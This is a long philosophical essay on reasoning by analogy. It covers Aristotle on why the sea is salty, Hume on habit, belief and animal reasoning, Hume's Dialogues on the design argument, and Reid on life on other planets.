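Aristotle has good evidence that sea water has something dissolved in it, but much weaker evidence that this substance is a residue like ash or that it arrived in the rain. He says he knows by experiment that salt water turns fresh when it evaporates and condenses again. He also notes that eggs float in strong brine, and that ships loaded in a river ride higher when they reach the sea. None of this shows what the substance is or how it got there, and for that he has mainly the report that rain from the south and the first rain of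 autumn taste brackish.

Aristotle had also considered the idea that rivers wash salty earth into the sea, which is much closer to the modern explanation. He rejected it because rivers do not taste salty. Rivers carry too little salt to taste, but it builds up in the sea because the water evaporates and leaves it behind, as it did in his own experiment.

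## Hume on degrees of resemblance and the reasoning of animals

Aristotle explained why the sea is salty with a causal principle that also covered sweat and ash. David Hume thought that people learn causal principles by seeing similar things followed by similar effects, so he could not use such principles to explain why anyone reasons from resemblance. He explained it by habit instead. Book 1 of the *Treatise* describes how habit produces expectations, then checks this account against the behavior of animals.

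### From habit to belief

Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions, such as what a person is seeing or feeling now, and ideas, which are fainter copies of them. When someone has often seen a flame and then felt heat, the sight of a flame brings heat to mind. As Chamberlain explains in *Hume's "General Rules"* (2025), the impression of the flame also passes some of its liveliness to the idea of heat, and for Hume a belief is an idea made lively in this way. This usually happens too fast to notice. In Hume's example, a traveller who comes to a river stops at once, without recalling anyone who drowned.

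In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume says that the strength of a belief depends on how constantly two kinds of object have gone together and on how closely the present object resembles the earlier ones. He illustrates the first factor with ships. If 19 out of every 20 ships have come back to port, a person watching one leave expects it to return, but less firmly than if all of them had. Now suppose that every ship has come back, but the one leaving is of an unfamiliar design. The belief is again weaker, this time because the ship is less like the earlier ones. Hume calls this probability from analogy, and he gives no numerical measure of resemblance.

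In the next section of the *Treatise*, Hume remarks that a man who usually eats pears or peaches will make do with melons, and that someone who became a drunkard on red wine will take white almost as eagerly. He thinks habit affects belief in the same way as appetite, carrying over to similar things but losing some of its force with every difference.

Habits build up slowly, and Hume says that the first instance has little or no force. Yet adults often draw a conclusion from one careful experiment, and Schaumann had only morphine as a precedent. Hume answers that adults have acquired a second, more general habit. They have seen similar causes followed by similar effects so often that a single well-made observation is enough to create a new expectation.

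### Why all such reasoning is analogy

In the *Treatise*, Hume treats analogy as one of several kinds of probability. In section 9 of the *Enquiry*, "Of the Reason of Animals", he extends the word to all our inferences about matters of fact, which he says rest on "a species of Analogy".

The wider use follows from Hume's earlier account of resemblance. Our past experience is of other objects, so we can apply it to the one now in view only if they are alike. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar piece of iron expects it to be heavy because other iron was. Hume calls this analogy perfect, and nobody doubts the conclusion. A frog or a fish resembles other animals less exactly, so proof that blood circulates in one of them creates a "strong presumption" that it circulates in all animals.

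On this view, a pharmacologist who generalises from forty drugs reasons in the same way as Schaumann, who argued from one, but with different amounts of repetition and resemblance.

### Which resemblances ought to count

Hume imagines a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows that the bars will hold him, but he trembles when he looks down. His situation resembles that of someone about to fall in its most striking features, the height and the drop, but differs in the feature that matters, because the cage supports him. If we should be as confident in a belief as the overall resemblance makes us, he would be right to expect a fall.

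Hume therefore separates the circumstances that are essential to an effect from those that merely accompany it, and promises rules for telling them apart. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, takes these to be the eight rules that follow two sections later. Three of them, from Hume's *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, bear directly on analogy:

- Rule 4: a given cause has the same effect every time, and a given effect has only one kind of cause.
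- Rule 5: when different objects produce the same effect, they do so through some quality they have in common.
- Rule 6: when two similar objects have different effects, something in which they differ is responsible.

Schaumann followed rule 5 when he looked for a structure that morphine and meperidine share, and found the carbon atom with its four neighbours. Under rule 6, if another leader had a bodyguard but never became a tyrant, some difference between him and Peisistratus, such as who commanded the guards, would explain why. Both rules require at least two cases with known effects, so they are little help to someone who has only one source case and has not yet observed the target. Hume calls such rules easy to invent and extremely difficult to apply.

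The second half of rule 4 is the doubtful part. Fire and friction, for example, both produce heat. Hume would reply, citing rule 5, that different causes of the same effect must share some quality that is the real cause. But that quality may be much less than expected, and finding it requires further experiments.

### Explaining a belief and justifying it

None of this shows that resemblance is a good guide. Hume says in the *Treatise* that people expect the future to be like the past purely out of habit, and that this expectation "is not founded on arguments of any kind". In *Essays and treatises*, a collection that includes the *Enquiry*, he gives one reason for ruling out argument. If reason drew the conclusion, one instance would support it as well as a thousand, but people want a long run of instances because they have found that eggs that look alike can taste different. An account of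 this kind can explain why Schaumann came to expect pain relief, but it cannot show whether he was justified in expecting it.

Hume nevertheless thinks that some of these beliefs are better than others. He reports that philosophers accept probabilities from analogy as "reasonable foundations of belief", and he contrasts them with prejudices, such as the conviction that no Irishman can be witty. Both come from habit, but a wise person checks a hasty generalisation against broader experience of how causes work. Hume remarks that sceptics may enjoy seeing philosophy rescued by the same principle that threatens to ruin it.

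The check comes from experience, so we can use it to rank one expectation above another but not to answer someone who doubts that experience teaches anything about new cases. How far Hume meant to criticise such beliefs depends partly on what he meant by "reason", and his readers disagree about that. According to *Hume on Induction and the Faculties*, Allison has joined Millican in stressing Hume's view of reason as a kind of perception, though Allison agrees with Garrett and Owen that Hume's famous argument is mostly about inference.

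### From people to animals and back

At the end of his rules Hume worries about how little success he may have had, and decides to widen the range of his experiments by looking at animals. The argument of Hume, in *Of the reason of animals*, together with the later version in the *Enquiry*, comes to this:

1. People know from their own consciousness that thought and reason guide them when they adapt means to ends, for example to avoid pain.
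2. Animals act in similar ways towards similar ends.
3. Similar effects have similar causes, so thought and reason probably guide animals too.
4. By the same principle, whatever produces these mental operations in people probably produces them in animals.
5. So a theory of any mental operation that people and animals share must fit both.
6. Animals cannot follow a subtle argument, such as a proof that nature is uniform.
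7. So subtle argument does not explain how animals learn from experience, and probably does not explain how people do.
8. Habit could explain it in both.

Hume calls the requirement in step 5 a "touchstone", after the stone jewellers used to test gold. Up to step 3 his source is people, whose thoughts he knows about, and his target is animals. In step 7 he reverses the two and argues from animals to people, because he considers it obvious that animals use no philosophical argument. Fry (2016), in *Skeptical Influences on Hume's View of Animal Reasoning*, uses this reversal to distinguish Hume from Sextus Empiricus, Montaigne and Bayle, who drew conclusions about animals from their likeness to humans. Fry therefore doubts that Hume took the argument from them, and finds the same comparison in Hobbes and Locke.

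Hume gives several examples. A dog infers from its master's tone of voice that he is angry and expects a beating. If the beating follows one signal for a while and then another, the dog changes its expectation to match. A horse that knows the fields will not try a jump too high for it. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Hume notes that young animals lack this cunning, which suggests that the old ones learned it.

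Hume attributes other animal behaviour to instinct rather than learning, because it far exceeds the animal's ordinary abilities and hardly improves with practice. A bird, for example, chooses the place and materials for its nest and sits on the eggs for the right time, with what the *Treatise* describes as the care of a chemist at the most delicate work. Hume then reduces the contrast by calling reasoning from experience an instinct as well. He argues that nobody can say why past experience makes us expect anything, any more than they can say why a bird knows how to hatch eggs.

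### Similar behaviour, different causes

The nesting bird is a problem for the first half of the argument. It adapts means to ends as well as any animal Hume mentions, yet he does not think it works out what to do from experience. So adapting means to ends cannot be a reliable sign of the kind of reasoning he wants to find.

The dog and its changing signals are better evidence. The trainer alters only the dog's experience, and the dog's expectation changes with it, so by Hume's rule 6 the difference in experience must be responsible for the difference in behaviour. The example also answers the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who, Mattey notes, had treated the apparent intelligence of animals as evidence only of the intelligence of God, who designed them. A designer could build a dog to run from fire, but a dog's response to an arbitrary sign depends on its own past experience, so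 it must have some means of retaining that experience.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* objects that toy robot dogs, computers and radios behave in some ways like people who have vivid ideas, yet few people would conclude that the devices have such ideas. Having a vivid idea is also not the same as believing something. A person who has just looked down a railway line can close their eyes and vividly picture the rails meeting without believing that they do. If belief is more than Hume took it to be, the dog's behaviour is weaker evidence that it has beliefs.

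Hume was too confident about this step by his own standards. In the *Treatise* he declares that the first action of the first animal one picks will supply an "incontestable" argument, and he adds that there are millions of instances. But people can observe the inner cause of behaviour directly only in themselves, which is a difficulty even for beliefs about other people's minds. Watching more animals shows how common the behaviour is but adds little about its cause, just as testing morphine on more mice would have taught Schaumann little about meperidine. And since animals only partly resemble people, Hume's theory of analogy calls for less than full belief. He is more careful in the *Enquiry*, where he begins by hoping only that animals will lend the theory "additional authority".

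The second half of the argument depends only on people and animals sharing a way of learning from experience, whatever it feels like to them. Hume also compares adults with small children, who are closer to them than dogs are. Children learn to avoid a flame before they could follow a proof about the uniformity of nature, and they do not seem to replace this way of learning when they grow up. Someone could still maintain that adults reach by argument the conclusions that children reach by habit, but they would have to explain why philosophers have such trouble finding that argument.

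The test can also be used against Hume. Later in the *Treatise*, he explains the belief in lasting objects by an elaborate process in which the mind notices patterns among its impressions and glosses over the gaps between them. A dog recognises its master after an absence, but it is not clear that the dog goes through this process.

### Why people reason better than animals

If habit produces all reasoning about matters of fact, people and animals should reason equally well, and so should any two people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes had concluded that animals lack thought because they never use signs to declare it, and that they lack reason because their skills don't transfer to new situations. Hume's rule 6 requires Hume to find a cause for such differences.

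In a long note to the *Enquiry*, Hume lists nine ways in which one person may reason better than another. He says that once we understand these differences, we shall easily understand the difference between people and animals. People differ in memory, attention and powers of observation. Some can take in a more complicated set of causes, follow a longer chain of consequences, or think for longer without muddling their ideas. Some are better at separating the circumstance that matters from those around it, and less likely to generalise hastily. People with more experience, or a readier supply of analogies, reason better by analogy. Prejudice and party feeling distort some minds more than others, and books and conversation extend the experience of those who have access to them.

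Several items fit his theory well. A creature with a poor memory will form fewer habits, and one without language cannot gain experience from books. Separating the relevant circumstance from the rest is harder to fit, because it requires the rules in the *Treatise*, which animals do not consult. Chamberlain reads Hume as an early dual-process theorist, someone who distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slower thinking under conscious control. On that reading, the caged man's terror is fast and automatic, while his knowledge that the bars will hold comes from the slower, controlled kind of thinking.

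Hume's touchstone, the comparison with animals, covers only mental operations that people and animals share, so it cannot show that slow reflection is also habit. Hume wants the conclusion about custom "universally admitted, without any exception or reserve", but the evidence from animals is too limited to support that. It does support the more modest claim that ordinary expectations don't depend on argument, which he applies even to philosophers in their daily lives.

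*Hume on Nonhuman Animals, Causal Reasoning, and General Thoughts* (2021) identifies three claims that Hume seems to accept but that cannot all be true: causal reasoning requires general thoughts, general thoughts require language, and animals reason causally without language. The article proposes that Hume needs two levels of general thinking, the more basic of which does not require words. A dog that cowers from any raised whip would need only that level. Galvão's *Inventing Society* instead attributes the human advantage to the imagination, which other animals also have but which lets people invent societies.

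### Inference in animals today

Comparative psychologists would not call most of Hume's examples inference. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, explains that they usually contrast inference with associative learning, in which an animal gradually connects two events it has perceived. Hume's example of the dog and the whip fits the description of associative learning. Signs of inference include succeeding on the first trial and doing better when the clues are causal than when they are arbitrary.

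In one standard test, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows an ape that one cup is empty. Many apes go straight to the other. When Engelmann and colleagues repeated the test in a 2023 study, chimpanzees chose correctly in 95% of trials. Melis reports a consensus that many animals make inferences, but psychologists disagree about whether any of these are deductions. Susan Carey and colleagues suggest that an ape may search the second cup because it is the only place left, without being sure the food is there.

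A harder version used three cups and two pieces of apple. One piece went into a single cup and the other into one of a pair of cups, so only the single cup was certain to hold food. Chimpanzees chose it 51% of the time. The experimenters, who set chance at 50%, therefore doubted that chimpanzees solve the easier task by logic. Melis is unconvinced, partly because the harder task also requires comparing probabilities, and adds in a note that one might question the 50% figure because there are three cups.

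The two-cup result is hard to reconcile with Hume's claim that "custom alone" leads animals from an object to what usually accompanies it. The cup beside an empty one does not usually contain food, and experimenters have run many controls to rule out association. Hume could reply that the apes have a general habit of finding things in one place after failing to find them in another. If that reply fails and his theory of inference does not fit chimpanzees, his own touchstone puts it in doubt for people too.

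## Hume's criticism of the analogy between the world and a machine

Hume argued that because people and animals behave alike, similar causes guide both. In the argument from design, the same principle, that similar effects have similar causes, leads to the much bolder conclusion that the world has a maker, because it resembles the things people make. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Cleanthes presents this argument. Demea, who thinks God's nature lies beyond human understanding, is shocked that Cleanthes rests religion on mere probability. Philo, a sceptic, raises most of the objections, and readers usually take him to speak for Hume.

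### Cleanthes' argument

Cleanthes compares the world to one great machine made up of countless smaller ones. His argument in Part 2 comes to this:

1. In houses, watches and other human products, the parts fit together to serve some end.
2. Human thought and planning produce that fit.
3. The parts of the world also fit together to serve ends, and do so far more finely.
4. Similar effects have similar causes.
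5. So the cause of the world resembles a human mind, but has much greater powers.

In Cleanthes' argument, human products are the source, the world is the target, and the inferred property is an origin in a mind. Cleanthes accounts for the most obvious known difference, the scale of the work, by supposing that the maker has proportionately greater powers. Jacquette (1985), in *Analogical Inference in Hume's Philosophy of Religion*, includes this adjustment in a formal version of line 4, on which similar effects probably have causes that are similar in proportion.

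Line 2 has to come from experience. Restating the argument for Demea, Philo points out that order alone does not prove design, because for all anyone could know in advance, matter might arrange itself as readily as ideas do. Cleanthes therefore has to rely on the observation that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, while the ideas in a watchmaker's head do form the plan of one.

Barker (1989), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Hume's Dialogues*, credits Hume with avoiding the deductive version of the design argument that Thomas Aquinas had used. In that version, whatever is designed has a designer, and natural things are designed, so natural things have a designer. The conclusion follows, but anyone who doubts it will doubt the second premise just as much. Barker also denies that Cleanthes needs a general statement like the one in Aristotle's war example, because someone who has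 owned several comfortable pairs of one make of shoe can be more confident that the next pair will be comfortable than that all such shoes are. This is plainly right about "all" but less convincing about "most", since a person who is 90% sure of the next pair would normally be fairly sure of most pairs too.

### Blood, sap and a house

Philo first argues that evidence weakens as resemblance decreases. Nobody who has seen blood circulate in some people doubts that it circulates in others. The inference from frogs and fishes, which also appears in the *Enquiry*, is less certain, and the inference from blood in animals to sap in plants is much weaker. Philo adds that more careful experiments proved this last inference wrong.

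People can be certain that a house had a builder because they have seen builders make houses. Philo says the universe is so unlike a house that Cleanthes can only guess that it had a similar cause.

This objection weakens the argument without blocking it, and the extent depends on which differences matter. Philo warns that a change in size, position, age or even the surrounding air may have unexpected consequences, and that only new experiments can show that it doesn't. This is sensible advice about an unfamiliar subject, but the universe's size might not be an essential circumstance by Hume's own rules in the *Treatise*.

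Cleanthes replies that the steps of a stair are plainly made for human legs to climb, and that human legs are also made for climbing. He admits that the inference about legs is less certain, but he denies that it is only a guess.

Barker develops the example by imagining an uninhabited island with a flight of regular ledges cut into a cliff, each at a comfortable height. Any visitor would conclude that somebody had made them, because people have seen many stairs built and have never found any that arose without a builder. They have no comparable evidence that structures as complicated as legs come only from design. Every leg that anyone has seen develop grew on an animal that had parents. This difference matters more than the one between flesh and stone because it concerns how stairs and legs come about.

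### Parts and wholes

Some of Philo's objections, if they succeed, would defeat Cleanthes' argument entirely. Philo asks whether we can infer anything about the whole of nature from human design, which is one small part of nature acting on other small parts. Watching a hair grow, he says, teaches us nothing about how a man is generated. He also doubts that we can infer how a world forms from the finished world, since even a grown animal is an uncertain guide to how a foetus grows.

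The objection fails as a general ban on reasoning from a part to the whole, because a doctor can judge all of a patient's blood from one small sample. The doctor has reason to think the sample is typical, since he knows that blood mixes as it circulates. Cleanthes has no such reason to think that the origin of watches is typical of the origin of things, so his argument lacks a premise it badly needs.

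Philo also asks why Cleanthes should choose thought as his model. Thought is only one cause among many, such as heat, cold, attraction and repulsion, and as far as we know it operates only on this planet. Philo attributes this choice to our partiality for ourselves, and compares Cleanthes to a peasant who thinks a kingdom should be run like his household. Cleanthes could answer that he chose thought because heat and cold do not fit parts together to serve ends. His choice would then be reasonable unless another cause also does this, and Philo argues in Part 7 that one does.

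### Other earths

Philo's most sweeping objection is that nobody has seen a world being made. He says we can infer one kind of thing from another when the two have always been found together. But the universe is "single, individual, without parallel", and experience of ships and cities is not experience of the origin of worlds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, we infer that a new house had a builder because we have observed a series of other houses together with their builders. The universe, by contrast, is a single effect that we have observed only in part, and we have not observed its cause. Temple (1992), in *Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design*, takes the objection to be that the universe's uniqueness alone bars any conclusion about its cause, and notes that the objection would count equally against a purely materialistic theory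 of the universe's origin.

Cleanthes replies that one could object to Copernicus in the same way, by asking whether he had seen any other earths move. Philo interrupts to say that we have other earths. The moon and Venus turn on their axes, the planets go round the sun, and Jupiter and Saturn have moons. Galileo, he explains, began by showing how closely the moon resembles the earth. Both are round and solid, have uneven surfaces, and are dark where the sun does not light them. Once astronomers gave up the old division between earthly and heavenly matter, they could extend what they learned about one body to the others.

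This is a good answer about astronomy, but it concedes that something thought unique, as the earth once was, can turn out to share descriptions with other things. Galileo found such descriptions for the earth, and Cleanthes can try to do the same for the universe by describing it as one of many things whose parts serve ends. Philo can reply that this single resemblance is weak compared with those Galileo listed. He would probably be right, but he would then be objecting that the resemblance is weak rather than that the universe is unique.

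Philo also overstates his case when he calls such resemblances the "sole proofs" of the Copernican system. In Part 12, he says that one great foundation of the system is the maxim that nature acts by the simplest methods. If simplicity can support a theory about the earth's motion, we do not have to rely entirely on observations of similar cases.

### Can anyone study a unique object?

Swinburne (1968), in *The Argument from Design*, answers that scientists regularly draw conclusions about unique objects. Cosmologists reach well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, and physical anthropologists study the origins of the only human race we know. Everything is unique under some descriptions but not under others. Even the universe shares a description with the solar system, since both are a number of material bodies in empty space.

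That is enough to refute a ban on reasoning about unique objects. But both sciences rely on processes people have observed elsewhere. Anthropologists know how inheritance works in other species, and cosmologists work backwards using laws they have tested on things inside the universe. Nobody has observed a mind bringing a law of nature into being. Philo can therefore drop the claim about uniqueness and still object that Cleanthes lacks the experience to support his conclusion.

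Swinburne replies to this too. Because a gas presses on the walls of its container as moving billiard balls do, physicists inferred that gases consist of particles something like very small billiard balls, although they could not see any. In general, if we know what causes one kind of effect and then meet a similar effect with no better explanation, we may infer a similar cause, even one nobody could observe. Each difference between the effects that requires a difference between the causes weakens the inference. Nineteenth-century physicists supposed that an elastic solid, the aether, carried light, but they had to attribute so many peculiar properties to it that they came to think the argument for it very weak.

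A designer might turn out to be more like the aether than like the particles. Physicists could also test the particle theory. James Clerk Maxwell predicted from it that a gas's viscosity would hardly depend on its pressure, and experiments confirmed this. It is hard to think of a similar test for a designer of the laws of nature. Swinburne does not assess the strength of the analogy, and says only that the whole argument depends on it. His reply therefore shows that the uniqueness objection does not rule out the argument altogether, but it does not answer Philo's complaint that the resemblance is weak.

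### The voice and the library

In Part 3, Cleanthes imagines a case in which Philo's objections would lead to an absurd result. A voice in the clouds speaks to every nation at once, each in its own language, and gives advice worthy of a being wiser than us. No human voice is nearly as loud or as widely heard, so by Philo's standards we should wonder whether it was an accidental whistling of the wind, but nobody would.

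The loud voice is a good counterexample to the idea that any large difference ruins an analogy, because we have only ever known meaningful speech to come from minds, however loud it is. It is harder to infer a mind behind animals and plants, since we regularly see them come from other animals and plants.

Cleanthes therefore adds a second example. He imagines that everyone shares one natural language and that books grow and reproduce like plants. A reader who opened one and found it full of argument and eloquence would know that it came from a parent volume, but would still be sure that a mind had produced the first one. Cleanthes thinks an animal's body shows even more design than a book by Livy or Tacitus.

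He is right that finding the parent of each copy does not explain where the first one came from. But in Part 8, Hume has Philo suggest that matter in constant motion might eventually fall into forms that preserve themselves, while any form with a serious defect breaks up. This would partly explain why the surviving bodies work, since a body whose parts do not work together dies. It would not explain why living books made sense, because a book would not have to make sense in order to reproduce.

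In Part 3, Cleanthes asks Philo to examine an eye and see whether the idea of a contriver strikes him with the force of a sensation. If the argument breaks the rules of logic, Cleanthes says, its influence on everybody shows that there can be good arguments of an irregular kind. But the man in the iron cage also felt sure that he was in danger, although he was safe. Philo does not make this objection in Part 3. The narrator, Pamphilus, reports that Philo looked "a little embarrassed and confounded", and Demea steps in for him.

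### What sort of maker?

If the argument succeeds, the world comes from a plan in a mind, and that plan must be as orderly as the world. In Part 4, Philo asks what put the plan in order. If similar order needs a similar cause, the planning mind needs another mind behind it, and so on without end. But if a mind can be orderly without a planner, perhaps the world can be too. According to *Who designed the designer*, present-day critics make this objection about complexity, arguing that any designer invoked to explain the world's complexity would also be complex.

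Cleanthes answers that we can give the cause of something without knowing the cause of that cause. Philo replies that scientists explain particular effects by more general causes, not by causes that are just as particular and just as puzzling. Swinburne sides with Cleanthes here, noting that chemists accepted molecules because molecules explained many phenomena simply, even though they were themselves unexplained.

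Swinburne is right about explanation, but the objection also concerns the evidence. Cleanthes takes order as a sign of a planner, and an orderly mind with no planner would show that the sign is unreliable. He might reply that order is a reliable sign in matter but not in minds, since steel never forms itself into a watch. Philo has already answered that, as far as anyone can see, matter orders itself whenever a seed or an egg develops.

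In Part 5, Philo gets Cleanthes to agree that the argument is stronger the more closely the maker resembles us. He then lists what else would follow:

- The maker need not be infinite, because the work we can observe is finite.
- The maker may be imperfect. We can no more judge the quality of this world than a peasant who had heard no other poem could judge the *Aeneid*.
- The maker may not be very clever, since a dull carpenter can build a fine ship by copying others. Many worlds may have been "botched and bungled" before this one.
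- There may be several makers, since many people join in building a house or a ship.
- They may be mortal, have bodies, and come in two sexes.

Philo says that, for all Cleanthes can tell, the world is the first attempt of an infant deity who was ashamed of it and abandoned it. Cleanthes replies that all these suppositions still involve design. This is a fair defence of line 5, but it does not show that the designer is anything like the God whom Demea worships.

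Cleanthes faces the same problem that Schaumann faced with morphine's other effects. He wants to infer that the world's designer is intelligent, as human designers are, but not that it has a body or makes mistakes, so he needs a reason for drawing only the first conclusion.

Swinburne offers two such reasons. A god who controlled only one body would have to rely on laws of nature to affect everything else, and so could not explain those laws. We should also suppose only one god until the evidence points to more, as we would with a murderer, and several gods would have left differences in their work, such as a slightly different law of gravitation in one part of the universe. The argument about bodies is better, because uniform work does not require a single maker. Several builders can produce a uniform house from one plan, and Philo had already observed that even foolish and vicious men often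 manage to carry out a plan together.

Jacquette accuses Philo of applying the rule inconsistently. In Part 11, Philo argues from the mixture of good and evil in the world that its cause is most probably indifferent to both. But every maker of machines we have known had a moral character of some kind, so by the same rule a maker of the world probably has one too. This objection seems correct, but Epicurus used the same form of argument to conclude that the gods have human figures, because nobody had seen reason in any other figure. Anyone who accepts the inference to a moral character therefore needs a reason, such as Swinburne's, to reject the inference to a body.

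### Rival analogies

Philo next uses Cleanthes' method to compare the world with things other than machines. In Part 6, he says that the world resembles an animal, because matter circulates through it, damage to each part is soon repaired, and each part helps to preserve the whole. By this analogy, God would be the world's soul. Cleanthes objects that the world has no sense organs, no seat of thought and no single origin of motion, and says that it looks more like a vegetable than an animal.

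In Part 7, Philo compares the world to a vegetable. He suggests that a comet might be the seed of a world, ripening as it passes from star to star and then sprouting in the surrounding chaos, or that it might be an egg. He also cites a story, which he attributes to the Brahmins, that an infinite spider spun the world from its belly, and says that this account would seem natural on a planet inhabited by spiders.

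Philo doesn't believe any of this, but he argues that if we must choose a hypothesis, our only rule can be the greater similarity of the things compared. He thinks the world is plainly more like an animal or a plant than like a watch or a loom. He adds that we see minds arise from animal birth every day, but never the reverse.

Rival accounts of the world's origin weaken Cleanthes' analogy more than further differences between the world and a machine would. If three incompatible accounts have equal support, none can have a probability above one in three, and with a hundred the limit is one in a hundred. Philo says in Part 8 that subjects like this allow "a hundred contradictory views", and he puts the odds against any of his own systems or Cleanthes' being true at a thousand or a million to one. Demea suggests that the accounts may be compatible, since a world able to sow other worlds would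 itself look designed. Philo replies that this assumes what Cleanthes has to prove, because trees, animals and nesting birds all produce order without understanding it.

Swinburne avoids these rival explanations by changing the premise. Cleanthes mostly appeals to arrangements of parts, such as the eye, and Swinburne admits that reproduction is a sensible alternative explanation for those. He prefers to start from the laws of nature, which a seed cannot explain because it needs them to grow. A watchmaker depends on these laws too, however. Swinburne's own examples are a singer and a dancer, who he thinks produce regular sequences by free choice, causing at least some effects that no scientific law brings about. According to *The Design Argument*, his controversy with the critic Olding was partly about the dualism this presupposes, and about whether a person's control of their own body tells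 us anything about an agent without a body.

### Two uses of analogy

Barker claims that the *Dialogues* contain two types of reasoning by analogy. Cleanthes' main argument is inductive. It starts from observed things, such as ships and watches, and draws a conclusion about the world that further observation could in principle refute. The other type compares arguments. When Cleanthes argues from stairs to legs, he also claims that the argument about legs must be good because it resembles a good argument about stairs.

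Invented cases are enough for this second type, as in Socrates' example of a crew choosing its helmsman by lot. No one needs to have actually heard a voice in the clouds, because the question is what it would be reasonable to conclude from one. Philo's example of the vegetable serves the same purpose. If Cleanthes rejects the argument from the vegetable, he should explain why his own argument is better.

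Barker thinks this is the only useful way to settle how strong an analogy is. Philo does state general rules, such as the rule that evidence weakens as resemblance decreases, but Cleanthes can accept them all and still maintain that the world is enough like a machine. This may understate how useful the rules are. The rule that only new experiments can show a difference to be harmless specifies the kind of evidence Cleanthes is missing.

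### Comparing explanations

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that design arguments of the kind William Paley made famous in 1802 compare two explanations of the same observation, and so need not depend on resemblance. If the parts of an eye would be very unlikely to fit together by chance, and much more likely to do so if someone had designed them, their fit favours design over chance. On this reading, the argument about the eye would be just as good if nobody had ever made a watch, so it doesn't matter that watches are made of metal and eyes are not.

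This avoids Philo's objection about blood and sap, and it explains why the voice in the clouds is so convincing, since the wind would almost never produce a sensible speech. It is not quite Cleanthes' argument, because Cleanthes says he is following the rules of analogy.

It also has limits, because evidence can favour a hypothesis and still leave it improbable, as the bent tail did in the cupboard of compounds. The result also depends on which rivals we compare. Design may account for the evidence better than chance does but worse than natural selection, which Darwin proposed eighty years after the *Dialogues* appeared.

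Sober himself raises another difficulty. To say how likely an eye would be if someone had designed it, we need to know something about what the designer wanted and could do. We know this about watchmakers from experience. We can't estimate the probability for the maker of the world unless we assume that this maker has similar aims, and that assumption again relies on a resemblance between the maker and watchmakers.

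### The remote analogy

In Part 12, after Demea has left, Philo seems to change his mind. He says that the works of nature bear "a great analogy" to the products of art, and that their causes must be proportionally alike. But he then stresses the differences, and calls the remaining dispute between believers and atheists largely one of words. He argues that believers admit that God's mind is immeasurably different from ours, and that atheists should admit two things in return. The rotting of a turnip, the birth of an animal and human thought probably have some remote analogy to one another, and whatever first put the world in order probably has some remote analogy to all of them.

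Philo ends by agreeing that the cause or causes of order probably bear "some remote analogy to human intelligence", provided that nobody makes this claim more specific, extends it to the maker's other qualities, or bases any action on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this qualified agreement a double reversal, since an atheist could accept the claim and still think other analogies just as good. Pamphilus, however, judges that Cleanthes came nearest to the truth.

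Philo can make the concession because he has made the conclusion so weak. Cleanthes started with an author of nature who plans and builds, and Philo leaves him with something that may be no more like a mind than like a turnip. As Barker notes, the weaker the conclusion, the better an argument by analogy supports it.

Philo thinks the two sides could argue for ever about the degree of resemblance, because nobody can measure it exactly. He compares them to people debating whether Hannibal was a great, a very great or a superlatively great man. But without an exact measure, it is harder for Philo to insist that the world is plainly more like a vegetable than a watch.

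## Reid on life on other planets and on comparing mind to matter

Thomas Reid agreed with Hume that an analogy weakens as the things compared become less alike. He thought no two things were less alike than mind and matter, and he blamed the habit of comparing them for many philosophical mistakes about the mind. He explains why in "Of Analogy", a short chapter of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). The chapter begins with the question of life on other planets, where he thinks analogy gives some support.

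### Life on other planets

Reid compares the earth with Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury. All go round the sun, at different distances and in different periods, and get their light from it. Several turn on their axes, so they must have day and night. Some have moons, and all are subject to the same law of gravitation. Reid concludes that it is "not unreasonable to think" that these planets may have living creatures of various kinds, and sees "some probability" in this. In his preface he is bolder and calls such life "very probable", though he adds that we know nothing about what the inhabitants are like.

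The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found Reid's argument "suggestive" and "not unplausible" because its conclusion is so weak. Moss on Mars would be enough to make it true, and moss alone is more probable than moss and people together. Others drew much stronger conclusions from similar facts. David Brewster, in *More Worlds Than One* (1854), wrote that once astronomers knew the planets' condition, "analogy compelled us to believe" that they must have inhabitants.

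Even a weak conclusion needs some support, and most of Reid's resemblances have no obvious connection with life. Sunlight and a succession of day and night might matter to living things, but gravitation also acts on bare rocks. Reid says that the planets' moons "serve to give them light" when the sun is absent, which would suggest inhabitants only if someone had put the moons there for that purpose.

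He also says little about the planets' distances from the sun. Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the sun as the earth is, so sunlight there is about ninety times weaker. Other important differences were unknown in 1785. Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and Jupiter and Saturn have no solid surface. Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the properties that might matter.

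### Two conditions and a warning

Reid says an analogy can make a conclusion quite probable when the things compared are very similar in nature and there is reason to think they are subject to the same laws. The planets meet the second condition in that they share the earth's laws of motion, but Reid gives no law governing life that they also share.

Medicine meets both conditions better. Human bodies are so alike that what cures one person will usually cure another, though Reid admits exceptions. He thinks that most political reasoning is also analogy, because human nature is so similar in different societies that war, sedition and poverty have much the same causes everywhere. This would give some support to Aristotle's speaker, who argued from one Greek war to another. But doctors and politicians can also draw on many earlier cases, whereas Reid knew of only one planet with life.

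Reid's example of how analogy can mislead comes from anatomy. Ancient anatomists seldom dissected human bodies, so they dissected the four-footed animals they thought most like us and assumed that people were built the same way. Modern anatomists found many mistakes in their work. Reid names nobody, but the best-known mistake is that of Galen, a Greek physician of the second century AD, who described a network of fine arteries at the base of the human brain. Oxen have this network, but Renaissance anatomists who looked for it in people could not find it.

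Reid draws two lessons from this. The first is that people naturally suppose things are more alike than they are, so an argument from analogy is probably weaker than it seems. The second is that nobody should rely on an analogy when more direct evidence is available. Once an anatomist has opened a human skull and found no network, the network in oxen is no longer a reason to expect one in humans. The ancients' analogy was a reasonable guess only while they had no human bodies to examine.

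### Thoughts as things that touch the mind

Reid thinks people compare mind with matter because they get to know material things first. Attending to one's own thoughts is hard, so people name mental operations after familiar physical ones. "Comprehend" comes from a Latin word for taking hold, and "deliberate" from one for weighing.

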